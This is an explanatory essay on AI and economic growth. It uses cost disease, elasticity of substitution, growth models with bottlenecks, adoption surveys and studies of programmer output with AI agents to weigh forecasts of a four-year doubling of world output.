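The economist William Baumol described this general pattern, known as cost disease, in the 1960s. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did a hundred years ago, while a shirt factory worker makes many times more shirts an hour. Factory wages rose along with output, and barbers' wages had to rise too to keep people in the trade, so haircuts are now much more expensive relative to shirts. Sectors where productivity grows slowly take a rising share of spending and workers, and growth in the whole economy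 slows towards their rate.

On an imaginary island with 100 workers, half make shirts and half cut hair. Each worker produces one shirt or one haircut a day, and the islanders always want one shirt with every haircut. Then a machine doubles what a shirt maker can produce. If 33 people make shirts and 67 cut hair, the island gets about 67 of each instead of 50, so output rises by a third. If shirt makers become ten times as productive, nine of them are enough, and output rises by 82%. If shirts need no labour at all, everyone cuts hair and output doubles, but it can't rise further until somebody finds a faster way to cut hair.

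### A share times a saving

Economists estimate the effect of small improvements with Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. Total output rises by about the share of the economy that the improvement affects, multiplied by the percentage cut in costs there. If accounting makes up 1% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 20%, output rises by about 0.2%.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied this rule to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which he first circulated in 2024. He multiplied four numbers and estimated a gain in TFP of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept his formula but replaced three of the numbers and got a gain ten times as large.

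| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs where firms use it | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of such tasks | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of image-recognition software, which estimated the share of such tasks that American firms could profitably automate at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel objected that keeping the figure fixed means assuming that AI gets no cheaper for a decade. The same study projected about 50% after ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year. For the labour saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, one with office writing (40%) and one with customer service (14%). Aghion and Bunel added a third, with programmers,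 and used 40%. Their 60% for exposed tasks is the least reliable of their replacements, because it comes from a study that counted tasks without weighting them by GDP. Across the inputs they considered reasonable, the gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate for the AI of 2023. In the published version, GDP rises by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* American GDP normally grows about that much in half a year. Later researchers used the same method with larger inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts about 42% of American jobs as exposed, meaning AI could automate at least half of their activities. If 42% replaced his 19.9% and his other inputs stayed the same, Acemoglu's TFP gain would double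 to about 1.5%.

The AI company Anthropic has also lowered its estimate of how much wide use of AI would add to American labour productivity growth, which had been 1.8 percentage points a year. In January 2026 it published data on how often its model Claude succeeds at the tasks people give it (Anthropic, 2026). Allowing for the failures cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, and allowing for the parts of a job that AI can't speed up cut it further. The data came from November 2025, and newer models fail less often, so the first deduction has probably shrunk since. Better models will reduce the second only if they also take over the parts of the job that people still do.

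These estimates all fall far below the 19% annual growth that a four-year doubling needs, but they describe an assistant that makes some tasks somewhat cheaper, not the AI that Christiano had in mind. Even if AI cut labour costs by 40% in every task in the economy, the formula would give a gain of only 23% over ten years. A boom of the size in dispute requires AI to make large parts of the economy almost free. Hulten's rule doesn't cover savings that large, because they change what people spend their money on.

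### What if AI makes part of the economy free?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another. If shirts become 1% cheaper relative to haircuts, people buy about *s*% more shirts relative to haircuts. When *s* is below 1, they buy more shirts but spend a smaller share of their money on them. On the island *s* was 0, because nobody would take a second shirt in place of a haircut.

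Let *q* be the share of spending that goes to the sectors AI is about to transform. Let *x* be the output of those sectors and *z* the output of all the others, both as multiples of today's. The usual way to combine them into total output *Y* is

*Y* = [*q* · *x*^(−*r*) + (1 − *q*) · *z*^(−*r*)]^(−1/*r*), where *r* = (1 − *s*)/*s*.

Today *x*, *z* and *Y* are all 1. As AI makes its sectors' output free, *x* grows without limit. Since *r* is positive whenever *s* is below 1, *x*^(−*r*) approaches zero, and so does the whole first term. *Y* therefore approaches (1 − *q*)^(−*s*/(1−*s*)) · *z*, which is finite however good the AI becomes.

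If the workers and capital that AI frees can't move into the other sectors, *z* stays at 1 and output rises by a factor of (1 − *q*)^(−*s*/(1−*s*)). If they can all move, the other sectors have 1/(1 − *q*) times as many workers and machines, so *z* rises by that factor and output rises by a factor of (1 − *q*)^(−1/(1−*s*)).

| Share of the economy that becomes free | *s* = 0.5, nobody can move | *s* = 0.5, everyone can move | *s* = 0.3, nobody can move | *s* = 0.3, everyone can move |
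|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 33% | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

Past a certain point, better AI barely changes these figures, so GDP would be similar under two systems of very different ability. If AI speeds up half the economy, *s* is 0.5 and nobody can move between sectors, multiplying that half's output by ten raises total output by 82%, while multiplying it by ten thousand raises total output by just under 100%.

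The two ways of writing the cap also correspond to two different obstacles. Under cost disease alone, workers can still move into the slow sector, as the islanders did when they all became barbers. A limit on permits or licences blocks that move. If the island had issued only 50 barbers' licences, it would have had 50 haircuts a day however cheap shirts became, and since the islanders want one shirt with each haircut, output would not have risen at all. Yudkowsky's examples, such as housing and medicine, are mostly of this kind. But plenty of slow work needs no licence, and restaurants, home care and most repair trades could take in many former office workers.

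Movement between sectors also takes time, which matters a great deal if takeoff is near. An accountant needs years to become an electrician, and a data centre can't do a nurse's job. The formula for free movement describes the economy after workers have retrained and the extra clinics and workshops have been built. Over a three-year transition, the real gain would be closer to the figure for no movement, even in a country with no restrictive laws.

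If output would otherwise grow by 3% a year, AI has to raise it by a factor of about 1.78 for world output to double in four years. With *s* at 0.5, AI would have to make a quarter of the economy free in that time if movement is free, or 44% if nobody can move. With *s* at 0.3, the shares are 33% and 74%. Cost disease alone therefore makes a four-year doubling difficult, and adding blocked movement makes it close to impossible until AI does most of the world's work.

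### How low is the elasticity?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, puts the elasticity *s* at 0.3. They call the slow tasks weak links. Software accounts for 2% of GDP, and if AI made it free, output would rise by 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less at 0.3. If AI did for free all the work a person could do from home on a computer, which is half of all labour, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. Both estimates assume that freed workers don't move to other jobs. If they found equally productive jobs elsewhere, the gain from free office work would be 78%.

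Computers provide their most direct evidence that *s* is below 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell so much that its share of income shrank even though people use vastly more of it.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against growth of 30% a year or more, and were far more optimistic about bottlenecks. They took *s* to be between 0.45 and 0.87, based on estimates of how easily American firms replace labour with capital. If *s* were 0.5, automating 90% of tasks would raise output a hundredfold. They thought bottlenecks would prevent massive gains only if *s* were below about a third, which seemed to them too low to fit the evidence.

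Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is just below that line, and they have a good argument for it. Firms replace labour with capital partly by giving machines tasks that people used to do. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour include this shift, so they overstate how well one task can stand in for another. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes such weak links. But the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 can't explain all of the disagreement. At 0.3 with free movement, automating 90% of the economy still multiplies output by 27, which would add about 18% a year to growth if it happened over twenty years. Jones and Tonetti predict slow growth mainly because they expect machines to take a long time to reach the last tasks.

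### Growth models with bottlenecks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had laid the groundwork in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019), which treats AI as the latest stage of automation that began long before computers. The share of income that goes to machines' owners rises as machines take over new tasks, but falls as the tasks they already do get cheaper. If the two effects balance, growth can stay as steady as it has been in rich countries, even over generations in which machines take over nearly every task. If machines eventually do every task, in research as well as production, growth can explode.

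Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American data since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950 and only bought better machines for the old ones, business TFP would have grown at least 87% less since then. The weakest part of this history is the record of which tasks machines took over and when, because Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's research tool. They call the measurement "heroic". If automation ran at half the speed in this record, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

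One of their results applies to the first years of any new technology. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Firms could therefore adopt AI very widely before it raises output much.

Jones and Tonetti ran two sets of simulations of future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth in GDP per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines in every industry start improving as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, growth begins at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. The model no longer describes anything real at that point, but growth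 climbs gradually for decades beforehand, so on this path a four-year doubling would come well before a one-year doubling, as Christiano expects.

These projections are still changing. In slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed a version in which growth on the faster path reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that figure to 2040 but expects at least 30% by then, mainly because it predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

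A bottleneck slows growth only while people still do the work behind it. A 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which innovations in one field help research in others, also makes the outcome depend on speed. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in the model can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti assume in both simulations that new ideas are made from the same goods that everyone consumes, so machines take over research at exactly the same pace as all other work. Yudkowsky's forecast, which Christiano disputes, depends on AI research advancing quickly while sectors such as hairdressing and house-building stand still. The simulations rule this out from the start, so they can't count as evidence against his forecast.

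### Regulation as a bottleneck

In these models, a task that the law reserves for people has the same effect as a task that AI can't do. Erdil and Besiroglu thought such laws were unlikely to stop explosive growth. Because AI promises its owners so much wealth and military strength, they expected control of it to look more like control of nuclear weapons, which has been patchy, than control of nuclear power. They also cited the Industrial Revolution, when England banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out of the country for decades, and by the 1840s the government had given up on the bans.

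But they were asking whether regulation could hold growth at its historical rate for several decades, and they accepted that it might delay the effects of AI. They estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. For Yudkowsky's prediction to hold, regulation has to last only until the decisive system arrives. England's export ban failed in the end, but a forecaster in 1790 would have been right to predict that it would still be in force in 1795.

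### The years before the last task

Full automation removes the bottleneck, because no slow sector is left for spending to concentrate in. Jones and Tonetti consider what happens if people always have to do 5% of tasks, which might include calming a patient with dementia through the night or running a kindergarten class. Output still rises a great deal, but growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

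Erdil and Besiroglu showed that steady automation brings slow growth at first and extremely fast growth later, because each task that AI takes over makes the remaining ones matter more. The table gives the growth added if AI makes another 2% of today's economy free every year, with *s* at 0.5.

| Already free | Growth added that year if everyone can move | If nobody can move |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4% | 2% |
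| 50% | 9% | 4% |
| 80% | 23% | 11% |
| 90% | 56% | 25% |

At this pace, a four-year doubling would come well before a one-year doubling, and people would see decades of unusual growth first. Growth would stay flat and then explode only if AI automated very little of the economy for years and then nearly all of it quickly. Cost disease makes the early gains smaller and the late ones larger, which brings the path closer to Yudkowsky's forecast, but it doesn't produce that forecast without a sudden burst of automation at the end.

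Shulman's claim that capable AI could more than double GDP even with strong cost disease fits the formulas well if workers can move between sectors. To double GDP, AI then has to fully automate half of the economy if there is no substitution at all, 38% if *s* is 0.3, and 29% if *s* is 0.5. If nobody can move, the shares rise to 80% at 0.3 and 50% at 0.5, and with no substitution even fully automating the other sectors adds nothing. The chatbot job coaches he imagined would help people move, for example by training an accountant to be a passable plumber in weeks instead of years, though he would still need a licence.

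Still, 38% is a lot. If AI did every job that can be done remotely, it would free about a third of GDP on Jones and Tonetti's figures, and those jobs include AI research. By the time world output could double despite cost disease, AI could already do the work that leads to a decisive system. In the years before that, when AI does perhaps a tenth of the economy's work cheaply, the formulas allow a one-off gain of 5 to 23%, depending on *s* and on how freely people move. Over a decade, that adds between half a percentage point and two points a year to growth. Economists would notice the upper end, but neither end looks like the start of a four-year doubling.

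Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI, because growth speeds up only after AI has removed the vast majority of them. He also argues that they could hasten the harm, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. A system that is superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else would add little to GDP, but someone could use it to attack the financial system. This is the closest mainstream growth economics comes to Yudkowsky's picture of an economy that looks ordinary until something goes terribly wrong.

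Bottlenecks can also slow the takeoff itself, because AI research has slow steps too. Someone has to choose which experiments to run, get the chips and wait for the results. Jones points out that computers invert matrices at tremendous speed, but people still decide which ones to invert. If such steps limit research as much as haircuts limit growth on the island, the decisive system will arrive later and the economy will have longer to absorb the weaker systems that come before it. Cost disease therefore supports Yudkowsky's view only if bottlenecks constrain the world economy much more than they constrain AI research.

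## How fast has AI spread since 2023, and has it raised output where it is used?

The growth models with bottlenecks mostly describe an economy that has finished adjusting to a new technology. Adjusting takes time, so slow deployment can keep output flat for years, even in industries where the law allows AI and no bottleneck limits production.

### How long earlier technologies took

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and about half by 1920. Factory productivity did not rise quickly until the 1920s.

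Old factory buildings caused much of the delay in the gains from electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines, so owners crowded the machines around the shaft, often on several floors. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shaft and belts. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and built single-storey factories laid out in the order of the work. Few owners would demolish a usable building to do that. The economic historian Paul David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers were not yet visible in the productivity statistics, as Solow had complained.

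Computers took less time to raise productivity. IBM began selling its personal computer in 1981, and American productivity growth picked up around 1995. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises research finding that companies' heavy spending on information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when they also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

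Reorganising work around AI costs money before it earns any, and statisticians record the cost much better than the result. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. For example, if some of the staff at a 100-person company spend the first two years after adopting AI retraining and redesigning the work, statisticians record their hours much better than the improvements they make.

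| Year | People reorganising | People producing | Output of each producer | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 5 | 95 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% before it rises by 20%. If the ten people had put up a building in the first year, statisticians would have counted it as output, but they don't count a better-organised company. Measured productivity is therefore too low in the first year and too high in later years, when the company benefits from the unrecorded investment.

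The J-curve makes weak early figures hard to interpret, because a technology that will raise productivity in five years can look the same as one that never will. The pattern also depends on the technology changing slowly enough for companies to finish adapting. If a much better AI arrives every year and each one requires a new way of working, companies could keep going through the early drop in productivity without reaching the later gains.

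Christiano would not expect that to last, because he thinks deployment lag shrinks as AI improves. A strong tool can fit into existing work as a new colleague would, so a company doesn't have to reorganize around its failings as it would with a weak one. Yudkowsky, who expects the lag to stay long because institutions cause it, gave another example in their logged chat. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing laboratory methods, unlike the first AlphaFold, but neither had much affected the world.

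The history fits Christiano's view a little better, since electricity took about forty years to raise productivity much and personal computers took about fifteen. But two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and both lags were much longer than the few years that people with short timelines expect before takeoff.

### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a sample of 1.2 million, and roughly 20,000 reply. It has asked about AI since September 2023 but has changed the question twice.

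At first, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In late 2023, 3–5% of firms in each size group said yes. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist, reports that the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%.

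In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", which includes simple tasks such as drafting emails, and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped to 17.3%. The share rose by about half among professional firms such as lawyers and accountants, but more than doubled among manufacturers, from roughly 5% to 12%. Most manufacturers that use AI therefore seem to use it in the office rather than on the production line, where it would have to help to increase the supply of goods.

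The Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. The new version refers to "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that the term was formerly AI, according to Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, a post by a programmer who writes about AI tools. The change seems to have made little difference to the results. The opening table of Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's record of the series, shows 24.6% of firms using AI in the last survey with the old wording, and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

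Other surveys give very different figures for the same country at about the same time.

| Respondents | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services, last two weeks | about 10% |
| US firms, November 2025 | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 17% |
| US firms, early October 2026 | the same | 25% |
| US firms weighted by number of employees, winter 2025–26 | the same | 32% |
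| US executives, weighted by number of employees, November 2025 | any of seven technologies, including robots and machine learning | 78% |
| The same executives | text generation with large language models | 54% |
| US workers, November 2025 | generative AI for their job | 41% |
| The same workers | generative AI every day in the previous week | 12% |

Much of the disagreement comes from company size. By Allen's figures, fewer than 1% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers. They also use AI most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. The executives' 78% also includes technologies that have little to do with chatbots, and Allen suspects that some senior managers feel pressure to report using AI.

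The trend in AI adoption is clearer than its level. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share using AI in any function rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October, according to Willison's chart. A year earlier, an investment firm had used the old series to argue that adoption at large companies was falling, but the apparent fall, from about 14% to 12% over two months, did not predict the following year's trend.

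Adoption varies by industry, but not mainly according to how heavily governments regulate the work. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers the months to early May, about 40% of information businesses and 34% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, against 14% of retailers. Health care, which Yudkowsky and Dourado both treated as a sector that resists new tools, was slightly above the national average, at 27.6% in early October. Licensing evidently doesn't stop clinics from using AI for some tasks. But adoption rates are weak evidence of whether clinics treat more patients, which is what the earlier arguments about doctors' time and clinical trials concern.

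Adoption has been steady, and firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported by the trade publication TechInformed, compared what firms expected with what they did six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, and it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

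### Faster than computers, but shallow

Americans took up generative AI faster than they took up computers or the internet. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the survey of workers in the table, found that nearly 40% of adults under 65 used it in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached about 20% of adults two years after it opened to commercial traffic. At work, generative AI at first spread at a pace closer to that of computers, but after three years 41% of American workers used it. About a quarter used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM's personal computer came out, and 37% did in 1989.

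AI has spread this fast partly because people already had computers. Anyone with a phone or laptop could start using ChatGPT almost immediately, often for free, whereas using a computer in 1984 meant buying one. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their employees. If the share of American firms using AI in some function kept rising at last year's pace of about 8 percentage points a year, it would reach half around the end of 2029.

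Most people who use AI at work use it for a small part of the week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% actively used AI, and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

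These executives expected slightly larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. That is less than half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, and about half of it would come from employing fewer people. Executives are no better than anyone else at predicting AI's abilities three years ahead, but they control their companies' budgets, and few seem to be planning for a boom.

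Many small businesses also use AI without depending on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had taken the bank's training programme. The share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 86% in August 2026, but only 18% of the users had fully built it into their core operations. Owners who join such a programme are probably more ambitious than most, so the 86% and 18% figures are likely to be higher than those for small firms in general.

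AI has saved little time so far when averaged over the whole workforce. Bick and his colleagues found that workers who used generative AI in November 2024 estimated that it saved them 5.4% of their hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. If the 41% of workers who used it a year later saved as much, the total would be about 2.2% of all working hours. If people turned every saved hour into equally useful work, output would rise by the same amount, adding about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over the three years since ChatGPT's release. However, a trial with programmers showed that people misjudge how much time they save.

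### What trials and pay records found

Trials of single tasks mostly find large gains. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% better. When a software company gave an AI assistant to more than 5,000 customer service workers in stages, the workers resolved 14% more problems an hour, and novices gained most. In randomised trials summarised by He and colleagues, AI tools cut the time programmers took on set tasks by 21–56%.

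By contrast, one trial found that AI slowed programmers down. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers in early 2025 and gave them 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well. It randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer on those tasks, though afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of current tools. The programmers' mistaken belief is a reason to prefer records of work done to people's reports of time saved.

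Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, and linked the answers to government data on pay and hours. The workers reported saving about 3% of their time. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out effects of more than 1%.

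Denmark's records do not measure output, however. If an accountant finished her work 3% sooner and used the time to check it more carefully, her pay and hours would not change, but her clients would be slightly better off. The result is consistent with AI having had little effect by 2024, but also with small gains that went to employers and customers. It does not cover agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, because they came into wide use only in 2025.

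### A company that set out to double its programmers' output

Programmers have used AI agents more than anyone else, and they leave detailed records. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 programmers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it is added to the main program. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

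The company met the target in its tenth month. The average active programmer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared how much each programmer's output changed after starting to use the tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same at that time. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain could be due to chance. But these methods may understate the effect, because they attribute the company-wide steep rise in early 2026 to the date rather than to AI, and almost everyone was using AI by then. The tools were not randomly assigned, so the true effect could be anywhere from the stricter estimates to a doubling.

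The programmers do not seem to have gamed the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting up work would have made it smaller, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine changes. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The difficulty shifted to reviewing code. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers rose by half, so pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also approved more code without comment. The share of changes the company had to undo stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain, would not show in that figure.

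Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code projects the company had created since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Electric motors likewise brought factories the largest gains in new buildings. Most large companies depend on code written long before 2022, and He and colleagues regard this company as close to a best case.

The study also bears on whether the lag shrinks. Output was 1.5 times its earlier level three months after a programmer started using AI, about the same after six months, and twice the earlier level after nine. If programmers need nine months of practice however good the tool is, the delay comes from people, as Yudkowsky thinks. If output doubled because better models came out in the meantime, Christiano has the better explanation, and a programmer who starts with today's model could double her output almost at once. The researchers could not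 separate the two explanations. When they tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, they found one as large as for the real releases.

### From code to customers

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier and compared the two for 30 weeks. They used the earlier year because many programmers in the week of adoption were probably already using AI privately.

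Among people who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in its first three weeks, the gain levelled off for months, then rose sharply when a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, was released in November 2025. The gain from an older tool that only completed lines as people typed did not grow, and that tool's model stayed the same throughout. This favours better models over practice as the explanation for the rise. But the early adopters had also had months of practice by November, and learning to direct an agent may take longer than learning to accept a suggested line. The evidence therefore favours Christiano's view on this point but doesn't settle it.

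The main finding is that much of the gain from AI disappears between writing code and releasing software. A commit is a saved set of changes, a repository holds a project's code, and a release is a numbered version that people can use. The table shows each kind of output as a multiple of what it would have been without AI.

| Output | Line completion only | All AI tools together, including agents |
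|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Programmers with all the AI tools changed 17 times as many lines and made 180% more commits, but they released only 30% more software. Line counts overstate the work because agents write long-winded code, but counts of pull requests and releases don't have this problem. Demirer and colleagues made the same comparison for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a program for packaging software, raised them by about 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside a programmer, so enthusiasm for a new tool can explain at most a small part of the gain.

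The release figures are the least certain in the table. Users of Claude Code released 29% more than before, while users of two other agents released almost no more. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the tools or their users accounted for the difference. They saw only public projects. Releases come months after the code, so some of the gain may have arrived after the 30 weeks.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with the same kind of formula that growth economists use for bottlenecks. Each stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort. The formula fits the line-completion figures best with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and three quarters of the weight on the previous stage. That elasticity is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, but the two measure different things, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their model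 is highly simplified.

Their two numbers imply a limit on how far writing more code can raise output. With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent *r* in the earlier formula is 3. If the supply of code became unlimited and human effort stayed the same, the next stage could grow by a factor of at most (1/0.25)^(1/3), or 1.59. Applying the formula to each later stage gives limits of 1.32 for commits, 1.20 for pull requests, 1.14 for repositories and 1.09 for releases. A tool that only writes code could therefore raise releases by at most about 9%, however good it became, and line completion had already roughly reached that limit by tripling the number of lines.

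Agents exceed the ceiling because they also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. The bottleneck moves as AI takes over more stages, so the ceiling depends on which work AI still leaves to people.

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large marketplaces and found that growth in new apps did not bring more use by customers. Apple's App Store had 30,000–50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new apps on Google Play recovered modestly after years of decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no increase. In the three marketplaces with good data on use, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat or falling.

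The share of new iPhone apps that failed to get ten ratings within three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are not giving people better choices, but that may go too far. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that get at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten still rises by a third. Some people could be better off with an app that suits them, even though they spend no more time on their phones. Little of this benefit would appear in GDP, since many apps are free.

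Software is a small part of American GDP, so even 30% more software of the same value would give GDP a one-time increase of only about 0.6%. The flat use of new apps suggests a smaller gain, although the app marketplaces leave out programs that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies.

### Why activity has risen more than output

The laws Yudkowsky blames cannot explain the gap in software, which is lightly regulated. His other complaint, that organisations are slow to use what they have, fits better. There are three plausible explanations, and each leads to different predictions.

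| If the cause is | Releases per programmer | Use and sales of the new software | Work waiting for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks inside firms | stay low until AI can also test and approve code, then rise quickly | rise along with releases | piles up |
| Early-stage lag | rise steadily among people who adopted in 2025, even if their tools stay the same | rise some months after releases | shrinks as firms reorganise |
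| Weak demand | rise, or firms employ fewer programmers instead | stay flat, and prices fall | stays short |

Bottlenecks have the most direct support, because the load on reviewers doubled and the gain shrank at each stage. The software company got past its bottleneck within ten months by letting AI do much of the reviewing. If that code proves reliable, bottlenecks of this kind last about as long as companies distrust automated checks. If it causes failures a year or two later, companies will have to bring people back to check it. A company could find out sooner by randomly assigning some teams to automated review and counting releases and serious faults in each group for two years.

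Early-stage lag is harder to test while the tools keep changing. If people who adopted agents in 2025 only needed time, their software releases should keep growing through 2027. Better models would also raise their releases, so researchers would need a comparison group that kept using an old model, as users of line completion did by accident in 2022. Those users' commits did not grow with practice, which is some evidence against a lag caused only by learning. But companies did not reorganize around line completion, so this case is little evidence about slower changes like the ones that made electric factories more productive.

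Demand is the explanation with the least data. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether people don't use the new apps because the apps are bad or because people never find them. A marketplace could test this by showing a random selection of new apps to more people. If those who install them keep them as long as people kept new apps in 2023, the apps are good enough and the problem is that too few people find them. For business software, the useful figures are sales, prices and the number of programmers that companies employ. If companies need only so much software, they will use the productivity gain to hire fewer programmers, and faster growth would have to come from the work those people do instead.

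## Have AI revenue and investment changed measured growth?

Software companies write far more code with AI but don't release much more software. Similarly, companies are spending enormous sums on AI, but the wider economy's output is growing at about its old pace. Both sides in the September 2021 chats made claims about AI spending that can now be checked against five years of figures.

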